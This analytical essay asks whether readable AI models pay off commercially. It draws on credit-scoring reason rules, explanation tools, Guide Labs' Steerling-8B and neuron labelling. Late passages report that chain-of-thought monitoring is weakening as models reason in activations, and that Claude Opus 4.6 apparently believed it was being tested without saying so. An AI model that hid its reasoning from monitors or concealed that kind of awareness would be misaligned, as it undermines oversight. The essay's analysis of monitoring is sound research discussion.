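Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to a passage quoted in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation.

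The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, but they can be very short. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The applicant has a right to know which inputs counted most against her, but not to see the formula, and a lender can often identify those inputs without looking inside the model.

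Bank supervisors added a separate pressure through their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or breaks the law by relying on a faulty model. This guidance may have affected model architecture more than the notices did. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in practice, developers must show that each relationship in a credit model has an intuitive, defensible link to default. It cites a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. An analyst can defend 20 relationships one at a time, but not the thousands of combinations in a large machine-learning model.

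The supervisors relaxed this pressure in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced the main guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 bulletin on the same day. The new guidance is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They mention interpretability measures, along with comparisons to other models, as practical ways to check a model's design.

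In May 2025 the CFPB also withdrew two circulars on reasons for refusal, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They included the 2022 circular, which had reminded lenders to check the accuracy of software that approximates a complex model. The agency then amended Regulation B. From July 2026 the regulation no longer treats a policy as discriminatory just because it has worse effects on one group, though the law firm Husch Blackwell warns in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that courts may read the act differently. The duty to give reasons is not among the three major changes the firm lists. Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but they have less official advice on how to produce them.

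### One refusal on a scorecard

Lenders were using scorecards before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. A scorecard gives the applicant points for each factor and adds them up, and the lender rejects anyone whose total is below a pass mark. The CFPB accepts two ways of finding the reasons for a rejection. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants.

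| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of limits | 15 | 40 | −25 | 38 | −23 |
| Late payments | 30 | 45 | −15 | 60 | −30 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 30 | −10 | 45 | −25 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 30 | −5 | 31 | −6 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 23 | +17 | 25 | +15 |
| Income | 55 | 35 | +20 | 38 | +17 |
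| Total | 185 | 203 | −18 | 237 | −52 |

If the lender lists four reasons, the applicant gets the same four whether it compares her with people near the pass mark or with everyone. If it lists only two, the first comparison gives card balances and late payments, while the second gives late payments and the age of her oldest account. So even a model simple enough to work out by hand doesn't have a single correct list of reasons.

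The lender can also see what would have changed the result. If the applicant had paid down her cards until her balances earned 30 points instead of 15, she would have passed. The lender can work this out because the points for card balances don't depend on anything else in her application.

### What lenders can buy instead

Scorecards belong to a larger family of additive models, which have the form

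log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the chance of default, b is a constant, x₁ is the applicant's value on the first factor and f₁ turns that value into a contribution to her risk. On a scorecard, each f is a short list of bands and points. An explainable boosting machine learns each f as a detailed curve by adding up many small decision trees that each use one factor. The curve can show, for example, that risk hardly changes until balances reach 60% of the limit and then climbs quickly. The lender computes reasons as it does for a scorecard. Some of these models also include terms for pairs of factors, and the lender must decide how to divide each of these terms between two reasons.

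Lenders can also keep a complex model but constrain it to be monotonic, so that its score can move only one way as an input rises. One more late payment can never improve an applicant's score, which is easy to defend to a regulator. But the constraint doesn't make the model additive. A late payment might still lower one person's score by 5 points and another's by 50, depending on the rest of their records, so the lender needs a further calculation to find the reasons for a particular score.

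Explanation software does that calculation, and it also works on models with no constraints. The most popular method is SHAP, based on the Shapley calculation that many UK financial firms reported using. On an additive scorecard, the usual version of SHAP gives exactly the gaps in the last column of the table, provided it averages over the same applicants. SHAP can therefore be seen as extending a calculation the CFPB already accepts to models that don't assign points. LIME, a rival method, makes small changes to one applicant's data, fits a simple model to the resulting predictions and takes the reasons from that model.

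The CFPB also permits any other method with "substantially similar" results. What this means for an opaque model is unclear, because there is no scorecard to compare the results with. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders to validate their methods but didn't specify how.

### How much accuracy is at stake

FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests financial technology, worked with researchers at Stanford's business school on the best public comparison. Blattner and colleagues used credit records of people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They built four models, and four technology companies contributed six more. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random person who defaulted as riskier than a random person who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

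| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (additive) | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Six company models | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

XGBoost ranks about five more pairs in every hundred correctly than logistic regression, which matters a great deal to a lender with millions of customers. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) reports that machine learning raised approvals by up to 4% in simulations at mainstream lenders' risk thresholds, which would mean about two million more credit card accounts at 2023 levels.

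But this gap doesn't show how much performance a lender loses by choosing a readable model, because XGBoost also had nearly 15 times as many inputs. Given the same 44 inputs as logistic regression, a neural network did worse than logistic regression. One of the company's models combined four generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and it scored at least 0.844, the lowest score among the company's models. Nearly half the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost must therefore have closed without trees or neural networks, unless the company combined the four models in a more complicated way.

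The company models also give an upper bound on how much monotonic constraints could have lowered a model's score. One of the six was an XGBoost model with such constraints on 187 of its 192 inputs. Blattner and colleagues hide which score belongs to which model, but the lowest is 0.844, so the constrained model scored at most 0.027 below the best and may itself have been the best.

The study wasn't designed to compare inherently interpretable models with opaque ones, and it didn't identify any of its models as an explainable boosting machine. Its logistic regression is probably more complex than the models lenders were replacing, so a lender with an old scorecard may have more to gain than these figures suggest. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* tested later models on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The most accurate one combined machine learning, credit records and bank account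 data. Machine learning with credit records alone generally came second, which again suggests that better data can matter as much as a better algorithm.

### How good the explanations are

Blattner and colleagues also tested the explanation software. They gave participating companies 3,000 applicants their XGBoost model would have refused, and asked for the four main drivers of each refusal. They then looked for other applicants who closely matched on those four factors. If the model would accept one of them, something else must have contributed to the refusal. In another test, they improved the four factors and counted how many refusals became acceptances.

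The SHAP figures here are for tools that listed only factors that counted against the applicant. The last two rows compare tools that use the same method.

| Test and model | SHAP | LIME | Four random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours accepted (lower is better), logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Neighbours accepted, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Refusals overturned, logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |
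| Refusals overturned, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons shared by two tools, out of four, logistic regression | 2.4 | 1.1 | Not tested |
| Reasons shared by two tools, out of four, complex models | 1.8 | 0.3 | Not tested |

SHAP did well on complex models, while LIME was only slightly better than choosing factors at random. A lender that bought the wrong tool could send thousands of notices with poor reasons and have no obvious way to tell, because "number of accounts" looks as plausible as any other reason.

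How SHAP's results were ranked also mattered. One company ranked them by size, ignoring whether each factor had helped or hurt the applicant. On the scorecard above, this would make income one of the four main reasons for refusal, even though it was in the applicant's favour. The researchers also tried this with free software. In the worse of the two cases, the model would have accepted 24% of the neighbours, compared with at most 6% for the other SHAP tools.

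Two lenders with the same model could also send the same person quite different reasons. When the researchers grouped similar inputs, as lenders do when they write notices, the better SHAP tools agreed on 2.3 reasons for complex models, up from 1.8. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which of several nearly identical measures to name. But grouping loses a lot of detail when a decision based on hundreds of inputs has to fit into four short phrases.

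Even the best explanations were of little use as advice to applicants. Improving the four factors that SHAP identified left 87% of the complex models' refusals unchanged, partly because each of several hundred inputs has only a small effect and partly because some applicants were far from passing. The law doesn't require a notice to explain how to get approved, so this weakness doesn't breach the rule.

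These tests can't establish that any tool found the true reasons, because nobody knew them, and the credit bureau that supplied the data had hidden the names of some inputs. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's charitable arm helped pay for the research, and both might gain from wider use of machine learning in lending. But the study is hard to dismiss as promotion, because LIME and some companies' tools did poorly.

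### Did the duty select readable models?

The requirement to give reasons probably delayed lenders' use of machine learning. Blattner and colleagues write that many lenders hesitated to adopt it, or adopted it in forms that limited much of its value, because they weren't sure they could trust the models and comply with the rules. A market report announced in FinRegLab's *Press Releases* had earlier found that machine learning was spreading more slowly in credit decisions than elsewhere in finance. Lenders also waited because their existing scorecards worked and smaller banks had little money to replace them.

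There seems to be no public count of which model types US lenders use now. The 2024 UK survey counted model types across all uses of AI in financial firms, not for credit scoring separately. US banks in an OCC working group helped develop FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which they would have had little reason to do if they expected to keep using only scorecards.

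The companies in the Stanford study give a rough idea of what suppliers think lenders want. Seven firms, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, offered tools for examining models, and four of them also supplied the study's six models. Only two of the six, the constrained XGBoost model and a proprietary model with 20 inputs, appear to have limits meant to make them easier to understand. The others included a random forest and a combination of five gradient-boosting models with 1,306 inputs. The companies might build more cautious models for a client than for a study. Even so, firms that sell to regulated lenders evidently did not consider a readable architecture essential.

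The duty therefore seems to have helped explanation software more than readable architectures. It protected scorecards somewhat for a time and encouraged modest constraints. But it applies to the reasons a lender reports, so a lender can choose the more accurate model and buy separate software to produce the reasons. In terms of the switching condition, a readable model adds little value because explanation software supplies most of what the lender needs. Lenders might have chosen readable models if regulators had rejected explanations computed after training, or had tested them strictly enough that most tools failed.

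### How far this applies to language models

Credit scoring suggests that a legal duty to give reasons may not make language models readable. A company will look for the cheapest explanation its regulator accepts, and may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Sellers of explanations for language models also have an incentive to work with whatever model the customer already has.

Lenders, however, have a much easier problem than companies that want to inspect language models. Their data comes in tables with columns that already have a meaning, such as card balances, whereas somebody has to find and label the features in a language model's activations. A credit model also makes one kind of prediction, and the lender learns within a couple of years whether it was right, while no single outcome would show whether a bank's assistant had answered all its customers well. Constrained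 credit models lose so little accuracy that lenders could have used readable models if the rules had required them, but a bank that gives up a leading language model for a readable one may lose far more.

Most uses of a language model also carry no comparable legal duty. The law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, but it usually doesn't require them to explain how an assistant generated an answer about fees. The new model-risk guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly, although the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

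If a lender let a language model decide who gets credit, the lender would still have to give accurate reasons, and a fluent explanation from the model might not describe the factors it had used. That could create demand for access to the model's internals. But the lender could avoid the problem by using the language model only to read payslips and bank statements and letting a scorecard make the decision. The reasons would then come from the scorecard, and a person could check each figure against the document it came from.

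## Models built to be readable and models explained afterwards

Few chatbot answers carry a legal duty to explain like the one lenders have, so a readable language model has to attract users for other reasons. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is the best-documented attempt at such a model. It performs much worse than many ordinary models of its size, and there is little sign that anyone outside the company depends on it.

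### Inside Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026. About 96% of the model is a transformer that turns text into a list of activations, h, at each position. An ordinary model passes h straight to an output layer, which scores every token it could write. Steerling has an extra part in between, the concept module, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe in the company's technical report. The module splits h into three parts:

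h = k + u + ε

Here k combines about 33,000 known concepts, which Guide Labs named before training, u combines about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learned on its own, and ε is the residual. Each concept has its own direction and a strength between 0 and 1. At each position, the module uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so every token's score splits into one contribution per concept plus one from the residual. Suppose the bank's assistant ran on Steerling and was about to write "fund", with a score of 4. The known concept "investment products" might contribute 2, the known concept "savings accounts" 0.5, the discovered concepts 1 and the residual 0.5. If the bank deletes the "investment products" contribution, the score falls to 2, and the odds of "fund" against any token whose score hasn't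 changed fall by a factor of e², or about 7.

To train the model this way, Guide Labs needed labelled text. It used another language model to tag 44 million short passages, merged the tags into the list of concepts, and trained a small model to mark those concepts in 11 billion passages. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. Guide Labs' automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The test covered a small sample of the concepts, but the names seem at least sensible.

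The labels show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not where. Training therefore compares each label with the model's estimate that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, P is 0.64. The model can raise P by activating the concept on any of them, including a wrong one.

Steerling is also a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with those it predicts most confidently, instead of writing strictly from left to right. Because it was trained with blanks throughout, software can estimate a prompt word's influence by measuring how the output's score changes as a blank turns into that word. An ordinary model isn't trained to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so they would be a poor substitute for blanks.

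The last kind of tracing links an answer to training data. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), refers to the data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues more cautiously describe software that searches the stored passages for those most similar to the answer, without claiming that these passages caused it. If the bank's assistant praised a fund in words much like an old brochure's, the search might find the brochure. But removing the brochure from the training data might not change the answer, because the model could have learned the same thing from many other passages.

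### What the linear path leaves open

A common objection to explaining models after training is that a probe can find a concept in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. Steerling partly avoids this problem because its output layer works directly with the concepts' directions, so changing a concept's strength at that last step changes the score by a predictable amount.

The exact sum is less impressive than it sounds, because the module calculates the residual by subtracting k and u from h, so the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are. If someone shuffled all 33,000 concept names, the contributions would still add up. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual could make the breakdown exact but nearly meaningless, and they train the model to keep the residual small.

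By February's measure, more than 84% of the contribution to each token came from concepts, and the technical report gives 87.6%. The percentage isn't the share of an answer that a person can read, because it counts known and discovered concepts together, and people have to work out what the discovered ones mean. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the known concepts added 5 to a score, the discovered ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the measure would attribute 10/11, or 91%, of the prediction to concepts, although the whole net score came from the residual. Nothing suggests that this example is typical.

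A concept can also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The contribution attached to "sports" would be numerically correct but would still mislead anyone checking for discrimination. They try to prevent this with training penalties, which is sensible, but no calculation on the linear path can show that the penalties worked. To test that, someone has to vary gender while keeping the sport the same and see whether the concept changes.

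The linear path also starts late in the model. It shows how active concepts raise the score of "fund", but not why the model activated "investment products" when a customer asked about savings. That activation happens in the underlying transformer, which is as hard to read as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they aren't claiming that people can understand the whole model. A list of concepts may satisfy a compliance officer, but an engineer looking for the cause of a fault still has much of the work to do.

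### What readability costs

Guide Labs compares Steerling with six models of about the same size. Compute below is relative to Steerling's, and scores are averages in percent.

| Model | Training compute | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned model, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
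| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | Not listed |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, reports that Steerling scores within about 10% of the other base models on average and ahead of those with comparable budgets. The first claim is about right, since the other base models' mean score is 57.8. The second leaves out LLaDA, another diffusion model, which used about twice Steerling's compute and scored ten points more. After further training to follow instructions, which a bank's assistant would need, Steerling scores 21 points below LLaDA and 26% below the average of the models listed. All six models are far behind the best models of late 2026.

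But these gaps don't show how much performance a model loses by being readable, because Guide Labs made training mistakes that could have happened with an ordinary diffusion model. Guide Labs says it hid too much of the text from the model late in training, and the model's MMLU score fell about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained too little mathematics and code. A later stage of training repaired much of the damage.

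A fairer test compares models that differ only in whether they have the concept module. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs at several small sizes, some as diffusion models and some as ordinary left-to-right ones. They conclude that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. Part of the reason is that the list of concepts is the same length whatever the model's size, so the module takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion.

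Even a fixed penalty has a price. In the ordinary left-to-right models, the error in predicting text (the loss) fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.06. At that rate, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs

1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18

times as much compute to catch up, or 18% more. A model whose loss is 5% too high needs more than twice as much. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run would notice either.

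The evidence that the penalty stays fixed is also thinner than Guide Labs suggests. Guide Labs writes in its summary that readable and opaque models improve at the same rate. In the report's fits, the readable ones improve faster, with exponents of −0.070 against −0.060 for left-to-right models and −0.072 against −0.053 for diffusion models. If these trends continued, readable models would eventually overtake opaque ones. Madsen and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, that the long list of concepts holds back the smallest readable models and so exaggerates the later improvement. The small runs did predict Steerling's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72, which shows that Guide Labs can plan a readable model. But there is no comparable opaque model against which to measure the penalty at Steerling's full size.

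The residual gives a better idea of the trade-off between readability and capability. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) described a design with no residual, in which only the concepts reached the output layer, and reported little loss of performance. But Guide Labs later compared versions with and without the residual, and kept it because the gap in capability was big enough. According to the February announcement, removing the residual from the finished model made little difference on several tests. These results are hard to reconcile unless the residual matters mainly during training or for other tasks.

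### Steering with built-in concepts

A model that already has a direction for each concept should be easier to steer than one whose directions researchers have to find afterwards. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and had another language model score the results from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average score for concept presence from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test didn't include prompts that simply asked for the concept.

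The technical report added that comparison, using 72 concepts and a version of the model from late in its main training run. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

| Stage of training | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Neither | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main training run | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main training run | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
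| Later training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text but damaged the writing, so prompting scored higher. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the steering score almost to the earlier prompting score. The later model might also respond better to prompts, but the table has no prompting result for it.

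Wu and colleagues had found in AxBench that prompts beat steering in ordinary models, but one might have hoped that steering would work better in a model designed for it. Guide Labs' steering method may help explain the result. To amplify a concept, the software adds its direction to the activations in several layers of the transformer, as steering does in an ordinary model. The effect then passes through layers that nobody can read, so it can't be predicted from the exact sum at the end.

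Suppressing a concept is closer to what the bank wants. In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), concept control cut the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers from 80% to 29%. One version copied the concepts active in the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the model's response to another prompt. The company says this did better than fine-tuning a different model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 corrected examples. It doesn't report how many harmless requests the model would refuse under the same treatment. A public assistant that still gave harmful answers to 29% of harmful requests would also need other safeguards.

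### An outside test

The most direct outside test of Steerling had a poor result. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could identify patients who needed urgent help from written descriptions. In the physician-written cases, it detected 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers changed the strengths of 20 concepts related to the type of hazard. The best setting corrected 17 of the misses but turned 25 of the correct detections into misses. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections, and the difference could easily be chance.

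Steerling uses at most 32 of its 33,732 known concepts at a time, so at least 99.9% should be inactive. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of concept strengths were below 0.01, which is therefore expected and doesn't show that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's output, as they suggest. A bigger problem with the test is that the model could hardly do the task, since it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. The version Guide Labs had released by then hadn't learned to follow instructions. It may have lacked the skill being tested, in which case steering couldn't be expected to bring it out.

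The result is still awkward for Guide Labs, because methods applied after training did better on an ordinary model. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, although Qwen itself caught only 65 of 144 hazards. Steering Qwen by adding a direction to its activations, at the highest strength, fixed 19 of its 79 misses and undid only 4 correct detections, but most of the errors remained. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ. A hospital that saw these figures would probably use the probe to raise an alarm and not use the steering.

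No outside group seems to have repeated Guide Labs' measurements of how much each prediction depends on concepts. Anyone can download the weights, so repeating them would be a fairly easy way to settle part of the argument.

### Looking for Steerling's users

Guide Labs' product is Clarity, a chatbot that runs on an instruction-tuned Steerling. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) describe it as an invitation-only research preview. Users can click on part of an answer to see the concepts behind it and similar passages from the training data. They can also amplify or suppress a concept and compare the results. Plant and Guo concede that changing the prompt can often have the same effect as amplifying a concept, but argue that prompts are unreliable for suppressing one.

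Their main example of suppression is not reassuring. Asked to describe a computer scientist, the model described a man. When they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and they concluded that users could be more confident in the chatbot's help with hiring. But suppressing nouns for people may only have removed the words that revealed the bias. An employer would need to know whether the model still ranked equally qualified women lower, which a neutral description doesn't show.

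Plant and Guo invite companies to become partners but don't name any, and no post title on Guide Labs' blog through October 2026 announces a customer. One post is about using a readable model to edit biological cells. If that attracts buyers, Guide Labs may follow Goodfire in selling to scientists, who can learn from a model's concepts even if the model writes worse than its rivals. Steerling may have undisclosed customers, but no public evidence suggests that users are leaving ordinary models for readable ones.

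### OpenAI's sparse models

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weight-sparse transformers, small models in which nearly all the weights are zero. This leaves few enough connections for researchers to trace the steps inside the transformer, whereas Steerling labels what comes out of it.

The models did simple tasks in the programming language Python. In one, the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't need and could follow what remained from start to finish. On average, the remaining parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

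Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same capability, partly because AI chips handle scattered connections inefficiently. A model that costs $10 million to train would then cost $1 billion or more in readable form, and far more to run. Banks could not plausibly pay a large enough premium to cover that. Better software might reduce the extra compute needed, but for now sparse models may be most useful for learning what to look for in ordinary ones.

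Sparse models and Steerling aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that making a model readable gets harder the more of it people want to read. Providing a list of concepts just before the output is fairly easy, while making the whole calculation traceable is not yet practical.

### Reasoning in text and reasoning in activations

Customers already use one kind of readable AI on a large scale. These models write out a chain of thought that anyone can read without special tools. The chain of thought doesn't always describe how the model reached its answer, but it has been useful enough for developers to monitor.

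In 2025, more than 40 researchers from leading AI companies and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning was worth protecting. They reasoned that a transformer has to use its written text as working memory when a problem takes too many steps to solve in one pass, so a monitor can read any plan the model needs to write down. They warned that this might not last, because training could change how models write, or developers could let them reason in activations instead.

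Reasoning in activations is attractive because it gives a model room to pass much more information from one step to the next than it could in words. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token a model writes can carry at most 17 bits. A list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, though much of that may be redundant.

Recent models seem to be moving away from readable reasoning. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey works at Anthropic, a competitor, but he reports a similar change at his own company, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The reported change to OpenAI's architecture fits this pattern, although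 a model can also learn to write less without a design change.

Customers seem willing to pay for better answers without seeing all the reasoning behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic have charged for all the reasoning tokens a model generates while showing customers only a summary. This is weak evidence that customers don't care about seeing the rest, because anyone who wants the best model has to accept the terms that come with it. But many open-weight models show their reasoning in full, so a buyer who valued it highly enough could switch. Better evidence about demand would be many customers paying a provider extra for the full text.

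Hidden reasoning lowers s, the share of inspection that text-level tools supply, so it could increase demand for tools that read activations, mainly among developers. Lindsey cites hidden reasoning as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work harder on monitors that read activations. But these monitors work on the models Anthropic already has, so the new demand gives developers little reason to change model architecture.

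### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Methods for explaining finished models have also improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

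Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true or easy to read, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Reading activations this way also takes a lot of compute, because it requires running another model as large as the first. But it doesn't affect the original model's capability, and the researchers have released versions for popular open models.

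A claim about neurons by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is a bigger threat to readable architectures. He disputes the standard view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that excited some of OpenAI's staff. He thinks most neurons begin with one concept and then add related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". A well-known neuron in an image model appeared to respond to both cats and cars, and he now believes it detects a V shape found in both.

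Cammarata estimates that about 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. He also gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

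The 90% figure can't be compared with 1.7%, his figure for GPT-2 XL in 2023, to measure progress, because the models are different, the tools are much better, and the standard for understanding a neuron has probably changed too. Cammarata also treats a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings, and almost any neuron can count as understood if "related" is defined broadly enough.

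One way to guard against this is to use a neuron's description to predict its behaviour on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, reports tests of this kind and finds that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Its authors, including Cammarata, all work at Goodfire, so the result needs confirmation by researchers elsewhere.

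Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is cautious about partial explanations, and an example from Tigges and colleagues shows why. They found a neuron for Colorado that, in rare cases, has to do with tornadoes, so the label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time but incomplete. In a model with a million neurons, the 3% or so that nobody understands would be about 30,000 neurons, and an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour can't assume they are unimportant. The commentary *The Beauty of Something Grown*, though otherwise hopeful, warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that.

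Even correct labels for every neuron wouldn't explain an answer, because thousands of neurons may contribute to a single fund recommendation and the bank would want an account short enough for its complaints staff to use. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as more of the network is labelled, because explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. His strongest conclusion is that this may be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls it highly speculative.

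If he is even mostly right, the commercial case for a model like Steerling gets much weaker. Developers could keep the transformer, avoid the loss of capability and pay a company like Goodfire to label the neurons. Guide Labs could still argue that its concepts have fixed names from the start, whereas an ordinary model's neurons have to be relabeled after each training run. That would save customers some work, but probably not enough to make up for a much weaker assistant.
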